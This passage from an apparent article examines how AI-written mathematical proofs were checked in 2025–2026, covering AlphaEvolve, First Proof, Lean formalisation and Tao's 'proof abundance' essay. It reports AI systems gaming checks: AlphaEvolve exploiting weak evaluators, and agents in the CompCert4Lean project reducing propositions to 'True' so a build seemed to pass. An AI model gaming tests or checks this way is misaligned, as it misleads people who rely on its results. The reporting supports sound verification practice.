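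Three failed searches for a solution may therefore provide no more evidence than one. A user can reduce this risk by telling the tool to ignore the problem site and by checking which sources it relied on. Anyone who posts a negative result can include the date, the tool and the search terms, so that readers do not mistake "not found" for "not solved".

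## Using AI to write proofs

Tao's thread put proof-writing on the blue team, where an AI tool is safe only if its checkers catch almost all of its errors. Mathematicians and AI companies have since used AI to write proofs on a large scale. The reliability of an AI proof still depends on who or what checked it, and the checkers have ranged from short scoring programs to specialists reading line by line.

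### Scoring programs

Before he wrote the thread, Tao was already working with an AI system in a blue team role, with its output closely checked. In January 2025 he and three other mathematicians began testing AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects. They published the results in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

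A typical task for such a system is to find a graph with 50 vertices, no triangles, no cycles of length four and as many edges as possible. A language model writes programs to search for such graphs. An evaluator, ordinary code that the user usually supplies, runs each program for a fixed time and scores the best graph it finds. The language model then writes variations on the high-scoring programs, and the process repeats. It does no harm if most of the programs are useless, because a computer can easily count edges and look for triangles.

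By late May 2025 the team had tried 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Team member Javier Gómez-Serrano said that an expert could probably have found any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields outside its members' specialities.

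The evaluator still had to be well designed, because the system could find loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, the system can score well with a function that is negative between them.

A good score on particular cases also doesn't prove a general formula. The team had this problem with Kakeya sets in spaces with finitely many points. These sets contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found promising constructions, and a second AI system, Deep Think, wrote proofs of formulas for their sizes. In three dimensions, the mathematicians compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated one of the proofs into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved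 elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. The mathematicians also had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so they checked the proof by hand.

### Experts as checkers

Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, did all the checking himself when he used ChatGPT on an open problem in October 2025. In 1983, Yurii Nesterov had proposed a fast method for finding the minimum of a function, but nobody had proved that it always converges to the minimum. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, but some of their steps were correct and useful, and Ryu put those into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine. He could check the proofs because optimisation is his field.

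First Proof, the project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, shows how this works when the person asking does not know the answer. In February 2026 it gave entrants a week to answer ten questions using AI models, which solved more than half with varying amounts of human help. Mohammed Abouzaid complained that the wrong answers contained strange, hard-to-check mistakes. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, similarly found that models made basic errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas. A referee can reasonably worry less about the easy parts of a proof when a human author has handled the hard part well, but it is unsafe to do this with an AI proof.

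The second batch of First Proof used stricter conditions. Experts refereed solutions from four AI systems for correctness and exposition, and all four systems were based on models that were public in late May 2026. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This measure is generous because only one of the four systems has to succeed, and someone who ran all four on a new problem could get a good proof and still need an expert to identify it.

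In January 2026 Tao described a trade-off in AI work on the Erdős problems, where tools that worked more autonomously could solve only easier problems. Problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another, was an early success for AI working largely on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated it into Lean. A mathematician who guides an AI tool through a harder problem checks its work along the way. That check is lost when the tool works on its own, but for problem 728 Lean checked the proof instead.

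### The major problems of 2026

In March 2026 Klowden and Tao wrote that a completely autonomous AI still could not resolve deep conjectures. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 prediction about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and they almost certainly had to examine the original argument closely to do so.

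In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had proved that more than 66% of the Riemann zeta function's "nontrivial" zeros lie on a single line. The Riemann hypothesis places all of them on that line, and the best earlier theorem put about 42% there. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that a staff member with no mathematical training asked the model to attempt the full hypothesis and left every mathematical decision to it. The staff member could not have judged the result. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked into specific gaps, and Lean checked a formal version. Later, an independent proof by a different method reached the same bounds.

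OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was checked in a different order. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to prove that solutions can break down when a smooth external force drives the fluid. Formalising the proof and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The proof settles the versions of the problem that include such a force, but most people who refer to the problem mean the version without one. Three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, said the problem "has apparently been settled". Lean had checked the proof before the announcement, but experts were still reviewing the 166-page report in late September, partly to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

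Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on related questions with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they posted Lean-verified proofs for two other systems of fluid equations. They held back a third result, on a modified form of Navier–Stokes, because they had not finished verifying it.

In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

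### What a proof assistant leaves open

Tao remarked in June 2026 that AI was finishing formalisation tasks within hours. Fast formalisation gives AI-written proofs a very strong red team, but only for the steps from the formal statement's assumptions to its conclusion. The statement itself can still be wrong, as in Klowden and Tao's example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which becomes false if zero counts as a natural number. Real projects have run into mistakes like this and other gaps.

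Lean may not have checked what its users think it checked. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a verified C compiler into Lean. The whole project appeared to build successfully, but an audit found that the main file imported none of the translated modules, so Lean had compiled only that file. It also found 1,091 propositions that had been reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. The team restored them before relying on any later check. An AI tool could make a mathematical statement trivial in the same way, although this was a software project.

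People also write faulty statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) began with 50 theorems from a leading journal, formalised and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. They also found seven other theorems that were false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The authors corrected these problems before releasing the statements for AI systems to prove, so using AI on the red team made it safer to use AI on the blue team. By early October the best system had proved 40 of the 50.

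According to the same source, FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 fixes for misformalisation by October. A misstated conjecture is often far easier to settle than the real one, so an AI system that tries every statement in a collection is likely to "solve" the faulty ones first. AlphaEvolve exploited weak evaluators in much the same way.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean files for ten proofs that OpenAI released in August. The statements that a person must check made up only 0.263% of the code, but checking them takes a specialist. The statement of the result on spherical codes introduced 60 definitions for four theorems, and the statement about the closest vector problem introduced 40, including its own version of NP, a standard class of computational problems. If that definition is subtly wrong, the theorem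 is about something other than NP.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a careful check of a proof whose Lean code was written entirely by AI agents. The proof establishes a result on which MIP\* = RE, a theorem in quantum complexity theory, depends. The team confirmed that the code contained no unfinished proofs and that the main theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program compared the theorem with a target statement declared elsewhere. Finally, the team and an author of the original mathematical paper read the statement and every definition beneath it, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions. An unintended assumption can make a proof worthless, because Lean will accept a valid proof of a theorem that assumes its own conclusion.

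### Proof abundance

In the thread, Tao considers where to use tools that make many errors. In his congress essay of August 2026, which drops the two-team terms, he instead asks readers to suppose that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level work at reasonable quality and cost. If so, Tao argues, mathematics will move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", and the difficulty will shift from finding proofs to everything that comes afterwards.

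Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, persuading other mathematicians to absorb it and build on it, and eventually putting the result into textbooks in its best form. The red team, in his earlier sense of the term, works mostly in the verification stage. AI can speed up finding and verifying proofs much more than the later stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up between stages. The backlog of unchecked AI proofs on the Erdős problems site is an early sign of this.

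Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. This rule is stricter than anything in the thread, by whose standards an AI-built proof would have been acceptable once the checkers had verified it. Under the new rule, the person who prompted Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis could not have published the result alone.

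Tao thinks better AI writing would not entirely solve the problem, because a proof can also be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers use these to judge where to slow down. An AI tool may present routine and difficult steps as if they were equally easy.

Events that autumn made him more critical of the race to solve problems. In September he and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration, which he posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, and argue that AI companies are harming mathematics by using such problems as benchmarks. In the slides for his October lecture, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he observes that users increasingly need no special expertise to obtain solutions. He adds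 that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing.

Two guest posts on Tao's blog develop the point about understanding. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. They accept that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes makes the result certain, but call the result an answer and not yet a solution. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, complains that AI often produces cryptic and needlessly complicated arguments, which others must work through for little credit.

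Their concern is justified, but a hard-to-read AI proof does not always stay that way. Mathematicians improved the unit distance result within weeks, found another proof of the theorem on zeta zeros, and simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Those were famous problems, which attract experts willing to do the work. It may take much longer for anyone to read an AI proof of an obscure Erdős problem.

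### Did events refute Tao's advice?

There is a fairly strong case that events overtook Tao's advice. He suggested in 2025 that unreliable AI might be more useful as a critic than as a builder, but its most important contributions to mathematics in 2026 were proofs. His essay with Klowden treated AI on the red team as the next stage, and about two months after it appeared, AI working as a builder began to settle deep conjectures. Anyone who had taken the advice as a forecast and avoided using AI to write proofs would have missed most of this progress.

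In November 2026, Tao told a Harvard audience that he now hands most of his coding (a blue-team job in the thread) and his literature searching to AI and keeps the mathematics for himself, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. He explained this in terms of skills rather than error rates, advising students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose.

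However, Tao's thread included an exception for using AI to build when the red team is good enough, and the documented successes fit it. An evaluator checked AlphaEvolve's output, Ryu relied on his own expertise, and Lean checked the proofs about zeta zeros, Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT. Success alone doesn't show that the red team was strong, so a major AI proof that mathematicians came to rely on without a serious check would count against Tao's view. None of the results described here is such a case.

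Tao's comparison between the two roles has held up poorly for theorem-proving, but his condition still holds. The reason is Lean, which lets a builder fail thousands of times without passing on an invalid step. Few other kinds of research have anything comparable. When Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation and physical science, the agents took weeks to produce papers and notes that the two researchers estimated would take months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and some of the results had machine-checked proofs, but much of the rest did not yet have a red team to check it.
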